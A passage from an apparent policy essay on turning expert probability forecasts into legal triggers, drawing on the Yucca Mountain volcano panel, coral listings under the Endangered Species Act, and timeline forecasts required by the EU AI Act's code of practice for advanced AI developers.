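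This is more reassuring scientifically than legally, because a small change could move the result across the limit. In a rough check using the ten means in the table, 25 of the 252 possible panels of five have a mean below 10. About 7% of panels of ten redrawn by Coppersmith and Perman's method also have a mean below 10. If the rule used the median of the members' means instead, about 20% of these redrawn panels would fall below 10.

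Differences between members accounted for only about a third of the variance in the combined result. The rest was each member's own uncertainty. The largest part of that, about 40%, came from having so few past eruptions from which to estimate a rate, and adding more volcanologists would not have reduced it.

The simulated panels also can't show what people who never joined would have said. Three of the people who declined, including scientists from the University of Nevada and from a research centre that worked for NRC, cited possible conflicts of interest. Colleagues at both places published estimates above the panel's. Crowe did join, although his laboratory, Los Alamos, had studied the volcanoes for DOE for years. The missing scientists would probably have raised the mean, so their absence doesn't explain why the result was above the limit, but it could have affected how far above it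 was. An eleventh member who said 1,000 would have raised the mean from 15 to about 104, but the median of the means only from 12.5 to 14.

### Critics and the volcanic record

Because the mean was above the limit, DOE had to model what would happen if magma entered the tunnels, including how much would flow in, how many containers it would reach and where the wind would blow the ash. The probability still mattered, because analysts multiply the radiation dose from an eruption by the chance that one happens. In that calculation, an estimate of 15 instead of 9 raised the expected dose from volcanoes by a factor of 1.7. When the estimate was compared with the limit, the same difference determined whether anyone calculated that dose at all. Exceeding the limit triggered only an analysis, like the review under the Clean Air Act.

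Scientists working for the State of Nevada, which opposed the repository, thought the panel's figure was much too low. They argued that the volcanoes near Yucca Mountain share a source of hot rock with a more active volcanic field to the north, and that eruptions could become several times as frequent. Some of them put the yearly chance of a hit as high as 1,000 in a billion.

Coleman, Marsh and Abramson (2004), in *Testing Claims About Volcanic Disruption of a Potential Geologic Repository*, compared that figure with the geological record. A computer model developed for NRC implied that, if the figure were right, at least 40 volcanoes should have erupted in the region in the last million years. Geologists know of only eight in the last 1.8 million. Coleman and colleagues also argued that a yearly chance above 200 is inconsistent with nobody having found a dike in the planned repository area.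 They estimated 54, with an upper bound of 97.

Coleman and Marsh also helped write the committee's 2008 report, which relies on this test to reject the higher figures, so the report is not an independent check. But the argument from missing dikes is easy to verify. The mountain's surface rocks are about 13 million years old. At a yearly chance of 1,000 in a billion, about 13 dikes should have cut through the site since those rocks formed, and the probability of finding none would be about two in a million. The critics could still reply that they expect more volcanic activity in the future than in the past, and no record of past activity can rule that out.

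By the same calculation, the expected number of dikes in 13 million years is 0.2 at a yearly chance of 15 in a billion, and about 0.07 at 5.7 in a billion. Finding none is consistent with both. The record is enough to reject an estimate a hundred times above the limit, but not to determine whether the true value is above or below the limit, so that depended on the panel's judgment.

To handle the dispute, NRC's staff let DOE use the panel's full distribution in its main case but required it to also show the results for a yearly chance of 100 in a billion. The staff used only that figure in their own assessments. The advisory committee called this overly conservative and wanted a range of 10 to 100 in a billion. The staff replied that they could judge any other probability by comparing it with the one they had used, because the expected dose from volcanoes rises in proportion to their probability.

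### The 2008 update

An aerial magnetic survey completed in 1999 suggested that more volcanoes might lie buried near the mountain than the panel had assumed. DOE convened a new panel in 2004 and paid for more detailed surveys, drilling and dating. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried volcanic rock was more than five million years old, and that the younger volcanoes were all to the south and west of the mountain. This was a good result for DOE, because young volcanoes to the east would have meant that the active zone extended through the site.

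Yet the new range of estimates was wider, with 5th and 95th percentiles of about 0.6 and 100, compared with 0.7 and 55 for the 1996 result after the change of layout. The mean was slightly higher than in 1996 and the median slightly lower. The data had settled some questions, but the volcanologists also considered more theories of how eruptions cluster in time and more complicated shapes for an event.

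A statute written on the assumption that research will make an estimate more certain could run into the same problem. After four years of work, the update also raised the mean, which was already above the limit, and lowered the median of the merged distribution, which was already below it. The wider gap made the choice between the two averages matter more.

### Mean or median for radiation doses

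Regulators did argue openly about averages in another part of the rules, the limit on how much radiation people living near the repository may receive. EPA's original limit covered only the first 10,000 years, and in 2004 a federal appeals court struck down that cut-off. EPA responded in 2005 with a proposal for the period from 10,000 to a million years, and its final rule in 2008 changed both the limit and the average:

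| Doses after 10,000 years | 2005 proposal | 2008 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit | 350 millirem | 100 millirem |
| Figure compared with the limit | Median of the projected doses | Mean of the projected doses |

DOE projects many doses because it runs its model repeatedly with different values for unknowns, such as how fast containers corrode. Suppose 90 of 100 runs give a dose of 10 millirem a year and the other 10 give 2,000. The median is 10 and the mean is 209. The repository would easily pass under the proposal and fail under the final rule. It would pass if EPA had only changed the limit or had only switched from the median to the mean.

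The median resists outliers, which is attractive over a million years because almost every assumption is open to doubt. But for volcanoes, it would give little weight to runs that assume frequent eruptions, which may be correct.

Besides objecting to the change of average, the State of Nevada accused the agencies, in comments on NRC's matching proposal, of a largely secret effort to get around the court's ruling. The change of average made little practical difference to DOE, whose projections were a few millirem a year or less by either measure. The final rule is still better drafted than the limit on unlikely events, because it specifies which average to use.

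### Where the project stands

DOE applied for a licence in June 2008. In 2010 the Obama administration and Congress cut off the project's funding, which in practice stopped it. NRC's staff finished their review anyway. Their *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014) found that the repository would meet the safety rules for the period after its closure, including those on volcanoes. But in the last two volumes, published in January 2015, the staff advised the commission not to authorise construction because DOE had not secured the land and water rights it needed (Power Magazine, *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*).

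As of 2025, the commission had not authorised construction. The licensing hearing had stopped in 2011 and not resumed, so Nevada's objections to the volcano estimate had not been fully heard.

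## Turning forecasts into findings that courts accept

Unlike the Yucca Mountain rule, which gave officials a number to compare with the volcanologists' estimate, the US Endangered Species Act sets no numerical threshold. A species is endangered if it is "in danger of extinction" in all or a significant part of its range, and threatened if it is likely to become endangered "in the foreseeable future". Scientists can estimate the probability of extinction, but an agency then has to decide whether that probability amounts to "danger" and defend its decision in court.

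### Seven scientists and 82 corals

In October 2009 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, petitioned the National Marine Fisheries Service to protect 83 reef-building corals. The agency dropped one species and asked seven federal scientists to assess the rest. The agency's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2012) describes how the scientists worked.

The team estimated the chance that each species would fall below a "Critical Risk Threshold" by 2100. Below it, a species would be so scarce, so scattered or so lacking in diversity that it would face an extremely high risk of extinction and have little chance of recovery. The team used this threshold rather than extinction itself because some coral colonies live for hundreds of years, so a species can be past saving long before its last colony dies. They did not define the threshold with a number.

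They voted using eight probability bands based on those in the UN climate panel's reports, with boundaries at 1%, 10%, 33%, 50%, 66%, 90% and 99%. The team published the votes in each band, converted them to numbers and ranked the species by average vote.

Such a mean can hide a split vote, as with the two panels of engineers. Suppose, to simplify, that each scientist casts one vote per species and that each band counts as its midpoint. If all seven choose 50–66% for one coral, its mean is 58%. If four choose 90–99% for another coral, one chooses 10–33% and two choose 1–10%, its mean is about 59%, so the two corals would rank next to each other.

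Riegl (2010), in *External Independent Peer Review of the Status Review of 82 Coral Species*, found a draft of the team's report thorough and its methods valid, but described the ranking as "founded more on opinion than fact". Riegl would have preferred measurements, such as the area of reef already lost to each threat. But most of the species lacked the population data needed for a numerical threshold, so the realistic alternative to voting was to give no estimate.

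### Why the votes did not decide the listings

The agency called structured expert opinion a valid way to assess extinction risk, but did not convert the votes directly into legal categories. One reason was the problem of split votes. Another was that species with mean scores of 49 and 50 could fall into different bands without any real difference between them. In the simplified example, one scientist moving a vote from 33–50% to 50–66% would raise the mean by 2.4 points, more than twice the gap between those two scores.

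The most serious problem was that the team had forecast the wrong event. The Act's test is whether a species is in danger of extinction, or likely to be in danger later. The team's forecasts instead used the Critical Risk Threshold, a condition worse than endangered because it left little chance of recovery.

The agency could still have used the votes to settle some cases. A species has to become endangered before it can fall below the threshold, which is a worse condition. If it has a 60% chance of falling below the threshold by 2100, it has at least a 60% chance of becoming endangered by then, and should count as threatened if "likely" means more than half. But a 40% chance of falling below the threshold doesn't show whether the species is threatened, because its chance of becoming endangered could be 45% or 90%. The agency could have used every vote if it had asked the scientists about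 the event in the statute, which is the species becoming endangered.

Instead, the agency built a "Determination Tool", which rated each species on its vulnerability to nine threats, its abundance and trends, and the extent of its range. Certain combinations of ratings led to a legal category. A coral that was highly vulnerable to warming and also rare could be classed as endangered, while an equally vulnerable but common one would be classed as threatened. The voting team helped apply the tool and thought the results were consistent with its own risk analysis.

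The tool was easier to check than a vote because the agency published a justification for each rating. But a missing rating had no effect on the result, so a coral could avoid a stricter category simply because nobody had measured its population trend.

### From 66 species to 20

In December 2012 the agency proposed to protect 66 of the 82 species. It listed far fewer in 2014, as NOAA Fisheries' *Listing of 20 Reef-Building Coral Species Under the ESA* reports:

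| | Endangered | Threatened | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 proposal | 12 | 54 | 16 |
| 2014 decision on the 66 proposed species | 0 | 20 | 46 |

The agency could not make a determination for three of the 46 species. It had listed elkhorn and staghorn corals as threatened in 2006, and it kept them in that category instead of moving them up to endangered as it had proposed.

The agency had extended its deadline by six months in September 2013 because of "substantial disagreement" about the data and analyses (Federal Register, 2014). According to the law firm Nossaman's *Citing disagreements over climate change data National Marine Fisheries Service postpones listing*, part of the dispute was over using global climate predictions to forecast what would happen to a particular species or place. Commenters also disagreed about how well corals can adapt to warmer and more acidic water.

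NOAA Fisheries' *NOAA Lists 20 New Corals as Threatened Under the Endangered Species Act* (2014) attributes the change to new information and to public comments that helped the agency refine how it applied that information. The agency's slides, *Final Rule Listing 20 New Corals as Threatened Under the ESA* (2014), explain that a new report by the coral specialist Charlie Veron gave much better data on where 66 of the species live and how abundant they are. The agency also put more weight on absolute numbers. A coral that divers seldom see on any one reef may still have millions of colonies across an ocean, and some of them may live where the water warms less.

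In this final method, officials described each species' range, abundance and vulnerability, then chose a category "in a qualitative, non-formulaic manner". The votes had no formal role. This was legal because the Act did not require officials to use either the votes or the tool.

The new approach had scientific advantages, since the team's report covered information only up to August 2011. But the agency changed the evidence and the method at the same time, so no one can tell from the totals alone how many of the 46 species dropped out because of better data. The agency could have shown this by also running the 2012 tool on the new data. A statute can require that comparison whenever an agency changes its method between a proposal and a final decision.

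The list also depended on who had asked for the assessment. Moore (2014), the agency's coral coordinator, explained in *Follow-up* that the agency had considered only the species in the petition, out of some 800 reef-building corals. The petition focused on corals in US waters, where the species with the smallest ranges generally don't live. The 20 were therefore the species most at risk among those in the petition, not among all reef-building corals. A probability trigger can miss risks in the same way if the regulator estimates them only when someone asks.

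### A list that does use percentages

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature shows what numbers in the Act might look like. Its criterion E assigns species to categories by their probability of extinction in the wild:

| Category | Probability of extinction | Within |
|---|---|---|
| Critically endangered | At least 50% | 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer |
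| Endangered | At least 20% | 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer |
| Vulnerable | At least 10% | 100 years |

The first two periods can't exceed 100 years. For a short-lived species, the levels correspond to steady yearly risks of about 6.7%, 1.1% and 0.1%. Using generations as well as years adapts the rule to slow-breeding animals, but it makes the result depend on an estimate of generation length. If a coral's generation lasts ten years, the coral is critically endangered if it has a 50% risk of extinction within thirty years, instead of ten.

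Assessors can rarely use criterion E because it requires a quantitative analysis, usually a population model built on birth rates, death rates and how both vary, and few species have such data. But a species needs to meet only one of the Red List's five criteria, and the other four are based on population decline, range and population size. *Half of Atlantic reef-building corals at elevated risk of extinction*, a reassessment of all 85 known Atlantic species, followed much the same approach as a 2008 assessment and added projections of when severe bleaching will start to occur every year.

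A drafter could copy this design by making a probability estimate one of several ways to set off a duty. In the solar-storm rule, the duty could apply if the panel's estimate reached 5% or if a storm destroyed more than ten large transformers. The second test would still work if a court threw out the panel's estimate. But each additional test makes the duty easier to set off, so the legislature has to check that they all reflect about the same level of concern.

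### What judges look for

An American court usually reviews whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and rationally explained how it connects to the decision, not whether the agency's forecast is right. The court judges the reasons the agency gave at the time, so lawyers can't make up for a poor explanation with a better argument later. An agency can also lose because it never made the finding that its statute requires, as the Benzene decision showed.

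The Endangered Species Act requires listing decisions to rest "solely" on the best scientific and commercial data available, so officials may not weigh the economic cost of a listing. They must decide even when the best available data are poor, but if better data exist, they have to consider them.

Courts have accepted forecasts many decades ahead under this standard. In 2013, a federal appeals court upheld the listing of the polar bear as threatened, which was based largely on projections of sea ice over 45 years. In 2016, another appeals court upheld the listing of a population of bearded seals based on projections to the end of the century. Oil companies and others had argued in that case that forecasts beyond 2050 were too speculative. The court agreed that these forecasts were more uncertain but still found them usable, because the agency had disclosed the uncertainty and explained its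 reasoning.

The leading case on the other side is *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), a D.C. Circuit ruling on right whales cited in the May 2025 executive order on science. Before the agency licenses a fishery in federal waters, it must judge whether the fishery is "not likely" to jeopardise a protected species. It had resolved uncertainties in favour of the North Atlantic right whale, which can die after getting tangled in fishing lines. The court held that the agency could not give a species the "benefit of the doubt" by relying on worst-case scenarios or pessimistic assumptions. In a passage quoted by the winning side, the Maine Lobstermen's Association (2023), the judges wrote that the law calls for "an empirical judgment about what is 'likely'". The D.C. Circuit (2023) set aside the agency's opinion as applied to the lobster and Jonah crab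 fisheries and sent the related fishing rule back to the agency.

Pessimistic assumptions that each seem reasonably careful may together produce an unlikely forecast. Suppose a forecast of whale deaths depends on three independent quantities, and for each the agency uses a value that it thinks has only a 10% chance of being exceeded. The chance that all three turn out at least that bad is 1 in 1,000.

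*Turning Tides*, a law journal article, criticises the ruling and reads it as preventing the agency from using predictive models to assess jeopardy. That reading seems too broad, because the passage about what is "likely" leaves room for models with realistic assumptions, and many forecasts would be impossible without a model. *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, expects the decision to matter beyond this dispute. The case concerned federal approval of fisheries, but the rules for listing species also refer to the best available data and to what is "likely".

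The two groups of rulings are compatible. The agencies in the polar bear and seal cases used long-range projections as their best account of what would happen, whereas the agency in the whale case used assumptions that it thought were probably wrong. A probability trigger avoids the problem in the whale case because a low threshold provides the caution, so the regulator can act on a 5% risk while openly saying the event is unlikely. A legislature can also write the benefit of the doubt into the law, for example by telling the regulator to use the fourth-highest of fifteen estimates instead of the median.

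### Long forecasts without probabilities

Climate scenarios usually come without probabilities, so an agency has to explain why it considers a particular future likely. The National Marine Fisheries Service did this in *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2020), its decision not to list the coral *Pocillopora meandrina*. The UN climate panel had assigned no likelihoods to its four main emissions scenarios. The agency found that recent emissions best matched the highest scenario, but that policies adopted since the 2015 Paris Agreement might lead to one of the two middle ones. It concluded that conditions up to 2100 would probably fall within the range of these three scenarios.

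This is a judgment, but readers can see its basis and challenge it. In its 2016 guidance, the agency had told staff to use the highest scenario when data were available. Since the whale case, an agency that used only that scenario would need to show that the scenario was likely, not just the most cautious choice.

A second team of seven experts rated this coral's extinction risk. The agency used the team's work as evidence but made the legal finding itself, stressing that it had "independently applied" the statute.

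The meaning of "foreseeable future" has been less stable. In 2019 regulations, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service limited it to the period for which they could reasonably determine that both the threats and the species' responses were likely (the draft had said "probable"). In 2024 they redefined it as the period for which they could make reasonably reliable predictions (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service, 2024). In November 2025 they proposed to return to the 2019 approach. A statute that sets a fixed period, such as ten years, avoids this kind of dispute but prevents the regulator from looking further ahead when the evidence allows.

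Courts have also become less willing to let agencies interpret vague words. A trial court in the polar bear litigation found "in danger of extinction" ambiguous and left the agency room to interpret it case by case. But in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Judges still defer to agencies on facts, and a statute can expressly give an agency discretion. A legislature that wants the regulator to decide what counts as a "significant" chance of a blackout should now say so in the law.

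### Who may supply the number

In American law, the safest arrangement is for an agency to adopt outsiders' probability estimate as its own finding. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company projects the cost of telephone subsidies and a federal commission uses those projections to set a charge on phone companies. The Court emphasised that the company only advises and the commission decides. A law that let a forecasting market's price trigger a duty without any official decision would be easier to challenge.

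If an estimate takes legal effect only when the regulator adopts it, the regulator can block an estimate it dislikes. The statute can limit this by requiring the regulator to adopt the panel's number within sixty days unless it finds a specified fault, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest or a calculation error. If the regulator finds a fault, it should have to correct it or convene a new panel rather than substitute its own number.

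The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires advisory groups to have balanced membership and hold open meetings. The Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees, like the team that voted on the 82 corals, but it could cover fifteen outside specialists on solar storms. Open meetings would make it hard for the specialists to revise their estimates in private. The drafter can exempt the voting sessions and require the regulator to publish the results afterwards.

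To defend its finding, the regulator should keep a record that contains:

- the exact question, including the event, the period and whether to assume that the duty applies
- how it chose the experts, and their financial interests
- the evidence they received, with its cut-off date
- each expert's estimate before and after discussion, with reasons
- the aggregation rule, and proof that the regulator fixed it before seeing the answers
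- replies to the main objections from the public
- a short explanation of how the estimate meets the statutory level

The record can identify experts by number if the law protects their names, but a judge may still need to see the names in confidence to check for conflicts of interest. The record should also state how to round. A mean of 4.96% falls short of a 5% level but meets it when rounded to one decimal place. Without a stated rule, someone would sue over that difference, much like the one between scores of 49 and 50 that worried the coral agency.

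### Keeping the estimate current

Almost five years passed between the coral petition and the final listing. The Act requires a review of each listed species at least every five years, and these reviews can change the listing. The agency listed pillar coral as threatened in 2014 and later moved it up to endangered in a Federal Register rule that took effect in February 2025. In 2015, it also listed *Siderastrea glynni*, a coral known only from a small captive population, as endangered. Its estimate of the danger had assumed that this coral was a separate species, and it removed the coral from the list after concluding that it was not.

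Five years is too long to wait between estimates of a risk that changes quickly. The solar-storm rule could require a new estimate each year and another within ninety days of a major storm or a large change in the grid. It should also say what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. It is safer to keep the existing duty in force and let anyone affected ask a court to order a new estimate, because a regulator could otherwise end the duty by letting the old estimate expire.

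### Why switching off needs a lower level

The Endangered Species Act uses the same definitions to remove a species from its lists as to add one, but its procedures make removal slow. The agency normally sets measurable criteria for recovery, must complete another rulemaking, and must monitor a recovered species for at least five years after removal. A rule based on a numerical threshold and yearly estimates would have no such delay unless the drafter added one.

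The next table uses invented estimates to compare a single 5% threshold with a rule that starts the duty at 5% and ends it only after two consecutive yearly estimates below 3%.

| Year | Estimate | Single 5% level | On at 5%, off below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | No duty | No duty |
| 2 | 5.2% | Duty | Duty |
| 3 | 4.8% | No duty | Duty |
| 4 | 5.1% | Duty | Duty |
| 5 | 4.7% | No duty | Duty |
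| 6 | 5.3% | Duty | Duty |
| 7 | 2.8% | No duty | Duty |
| 8 | 2.6% | No duty | No duty |

Under the single level, the duty changes six times in eight years, although the first six estimates differ by less than one percentage point. Choosing different experts could easily shift the estimates by that much. Operators would have to buy transformers, sell them and buy them again. Under the second rule, the duty changes only twice.

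The cost comparison that sets the first level can also set the second. If the transformers cost $2 billion and would prevent a $40 billion loss, buying them makes sense when the risk of that loss is above 5%. Suppose the operators could later recover $1.2 billion by reselling them, including the storage costs they would save. Keeping them then makes sense as long as the risk is above 1.2/40, or 3%. The two levels differ because the operators can't recover the other $800 million. For a precaution that costs little to stop and restart, such as a weekly report, the two levels could be almost the same.

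The forecast used to decide whether to end a duty has to estimate the risk without that duty. If the transformers that operators must keep have cut the risk from 8% to 1%, a forecast of 1% only shows that the transformers work, and the risk could return to 8% if the operators sold them.

A gap between the level that starts the duty and the level that ends it treats similar cases differently. At an estimate of 4%, an operator would have to keep spares if the duty had started in an earlier year, but not if it had never started. An operator could challenge this as arbitrary, so the legislature should state its reason for the gap in the statute or the official record, along with the resale figures behind the 3%.

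## Forecasts in the European Union's rules for advanced AI

In the American cases, an agency adopted a forecast and had to defend it in court. The European Union instead asks AI companies to forecast when their own models will become more dangerous. This request is in a code of practice, which doesn't impose any duty when the forecast reaches a particular value.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

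The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a code that fills the gap. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have confirmed that companies can use the code to show that they comply.

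Signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time, but the law applies either way. The European Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. It expects other companies to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, and they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Act gives a formal "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow official European standards, so CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, slightly overstates the signatories' advantage by using that term for it.

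The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said it would not sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Many signatories don't make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

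The Commission could not enforce these obligations until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

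### Companies write their own tiers

Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory writes a safety framework. For each systemic risk, the signatory normally defines measurable levels of capability, called "risk tiers", and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory also writes the criteria by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It can release a model only if the risks meet those criteria with a safety margin.

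OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 2 model substantially helps small organisations by removing the bottlenecks that stop them from attacking on a larger scale. A model can reach Tier 3 by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI decides how many that means. The public framework has similar scales for weapons and for loss of control, but no tiers for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that every signatory must assess. The omission matters because the code asks for forecast dates only where a company has defined tiers.

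CSET sees a benefit in companies setting their criteria in advance, because they can't then relax them just before a release. But the code lets a company revise its framework if it records what it changed and why, so self-serving changes are visible but still possible. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them.

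The code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office a standard to compare them with. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on each of their criteria would score 54%, three times the median score.

### What Measure 1.1 asks for

Measure 1.1 requires a framework to contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimates may be date ranges or probability distributions, and may take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The company must justify its estimates and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

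Companies forecast when they will have such a model, so a model used only internally counts. They don't have to give probabilities, and a range such as "between 2027 and 2029" would be acceptable. They can also ignore what the rest of the industry expects, because the clause says only that they "may" consider it.

METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers a more demanding version in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its template has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a stated number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until that happens.

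One of METR's sample tiers shows how a company might make such a forecast. A model reaches the tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose a company's best model can do this with two-hour challenges, so the length has to double twice. If the company's median estimate is that each doubling takes seven months, its median forecast for reaching the tier is 14 months. If it also thinks there is a 10% chance that doubling takes four months or less, and a 90% chance that it takes ten months or less, its 10th and 90th percentiles are 8 and 20 months. Its estimated chance of reaching the tier within a year is then between 10% and 50%.

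Other parts of the code also look ahead, and they have different consequences:

| Part of the code | What the company looks ahead to | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | When it will have a model above its highest tier so far | It records the estimate in its framework |
| Measure 1.3 | Whether its risks or safeguards are likely to change materially | It reassesses the framework, as it must at least once a year anyway |
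| Measure 4.2 | Whether a model's risks will soon be unacceptable | It must act before proceeding, for example by restricting the release |

The estimate in Measure 1.1 therefore informs planning but does not itself set off a restriction. If a company raised its estimate of the chance that its model would pass a tier within six months from 10% to 90%, it would have to update its framework but could keep developing the model. Even after the model passed the tier, the company would face no restriction if its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

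Measure 4.2 comes closest to a probability trigger, but its test is whether an unacceptable risk is "reasonably foreseeable", with no numerical threshold. A company's own forecasts could still affect how that test applies. If a company had recorded a 90% chance of passing a tier within three months and had not prepared the safeguards for that tier, it could hardly tell the AI Office that the problem was unforeseeable.

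Companies that follow the code also estimate the probability of harm, which is the other number a trigger would need. But under Measure 3.4 they can answer "unlikely" instead of giving a percentage.

### The dates that companies have published

Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. But CSET notes that signatories have to publish summaries only under limited conditions, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary, contains no estimate of when its models will reach the next tier. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic expects capabilities to improve rapidly "in the coming years".

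Companies have been more specific elsewhere. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel prizewinners in late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Neither statement refers to a risk tier. Altman's dates are targets, which a company can try to meet by moving staff and computing power.

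A closer match to the clause came in June 2025, when OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level of capability in biology. A month later, it treated its ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level. It did so as a precaution, without direct evidence that the model had. According to its framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. That is sensible safety practice, but it means the forecast came true partly because OpenAI made a cautious decision.

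### The proposal for an industry forecast

The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. In March 2026 the taskforce heard a presentation from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. Participants discussed collecting anonymous forecasts from the industry once or twice a year, and signatories raised concerns about what this would mean for compliance.

Companies might worry that an industry average would invite questions about their own forecasts. Suppose a company forecasts in its framework that it will pass its next cyber tier in 24 months, and the industry's average answer to a similar question is nine months. The code doesn't require the company to adopt the average, but the company must justify its 24 months, and the AI Office would have an obvious reason to question that justification.

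The office would benefit from this help. When the drafters finished the safety chapter in 2025, they warned that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" there, and they called for a foresight unit. In November 2026, however, the office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

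The idea of an industry forecast has had no such visible follow-up. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes the July meeting and mentions no decision on such a forecast. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published after enforcement began, interprets a different part of the code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for its risks.

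The July meeting discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some frameworks, which let a company consider pressing ahead because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A company could be tempted to invoke its clause early by a forecast that a rival will probably pass a dangerous tier within months.

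### Who knows the date, and who controls it

A developer has the best information about its next model, including how much computing power it has reserved, which training runs have started and how unfinished models score on its tests. It also has reasons to forecast a date later or earlier than it expects, since a later date helps to justify delaying expensive safeguards and an earlier one may impress investors.

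The developer also partly controls the date. It decides when to start training and when to run the tests that show which tier a model has reached. It can also change the forecast by redrawing the tiers. If a company expects to reach its next tier in thirty months and then adds an intermediate tier, it might expect to reach the new one in eight months, which moves the forecast by almost two years without any change to the models.

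Each company writes its own tiers, so averaging the companies' Measure 1.1 estimates would combine forecasts of different events. xAI (2026) and OpenAI both follow the code's four main risks in their frameworks, but two companies can measure the same risk differently. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. An industry forecast would need one shared question, such as when a company will first have a model that passes a named hacking test.

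### What anonymity and averaging would hide

Suppose five companies answer that shared question, and their chances of having such a model within six months are 90%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The mean is 22% and the median is 5%, but if the answers are accurate and independent, the chance that at least one company will have such a model is about 92%. Both averages are badly misleading for a regulator worried about the first dangerous model. The organiser should publish all the answers without names, or ask each company when the first model from any company will pass the test.

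Anonymity lets a company give its honest expectation without alarming its investors or inviting questions from the AI Office. Rivals that exchange their development plans also risk breaking EU competition law, and having an outside organiser combine the answers reduces that risk.

But nobody can score a forecaster without knowing which forecasts they made. Scores would be valuable here because these questions settle much faster than questions about extinction. Each company would make eight forecasts a year, one for each of four risks in each of two rounds. If a company gave a 10% chance to each of five independent events and three of them happened, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, since an accurate forecaster would do that badly less than 1% of the time. (Real events would be less independent, because one unexpectedly good model could pass several tests at once.) Companies could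 use this record when they set their safety margins, since the code tells them to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they do so.

It would be safer for the organiser to send each company its score privately and publish only the spread of scores than to publish each company's score under a permanent code number. There are so few companies that anyone could match a number to a name as soon as a company announced that its model had passed a test.

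The AI Office could also compare the anonymous answers with the estimates it already holds under each company's name. If the companies also had to answer the shared question in their frameworks, and the named answers averaged 24 months while the anonymous ones averaged 10, the office would know that some companies were giving regulators later dates than they believed. It could not tell which companies, but it could ask all of them for their test results.

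### What outsiders would add

Outside experts and superforecasters have less at stake than the company, but their forecasts would not necessarily be better. They lack inside information, such as when a training run will finish. Both groups have also tended to underestimate AI progress, so the dates they forecast may be too late. That is more dangerous than forecasting too early, because the company needs time to prepare safeguards.

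Adding outsiders' forecasts to the companies' average could therefore make it less accurate. If five companies give a 50% chance that one of them will pass the test within a year, and ten outsiders give 20%, the combined mean is 30%. The mean is closer to the outsiders' figure because there are more of them, even though the companies know more about the coming year. The companies' advantage is smaller for forecasts three or four years ahead, because nobody has planned those models in detail and outsiders can see the same long-run trends.

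A separate outside forecast would be more useful. The AI Office could ask a panel about each company by name, then require an explanation from any company whose own probability was less than half the panel's. A company that says 10% when the panel says 40% may have a good reason, such as having no large training run planned. It could explain this confidentially, and the office could use its power to demand documents to check the explanation. The panel's forecast would not have to be very accurate, because a company would only have to explain the difference.

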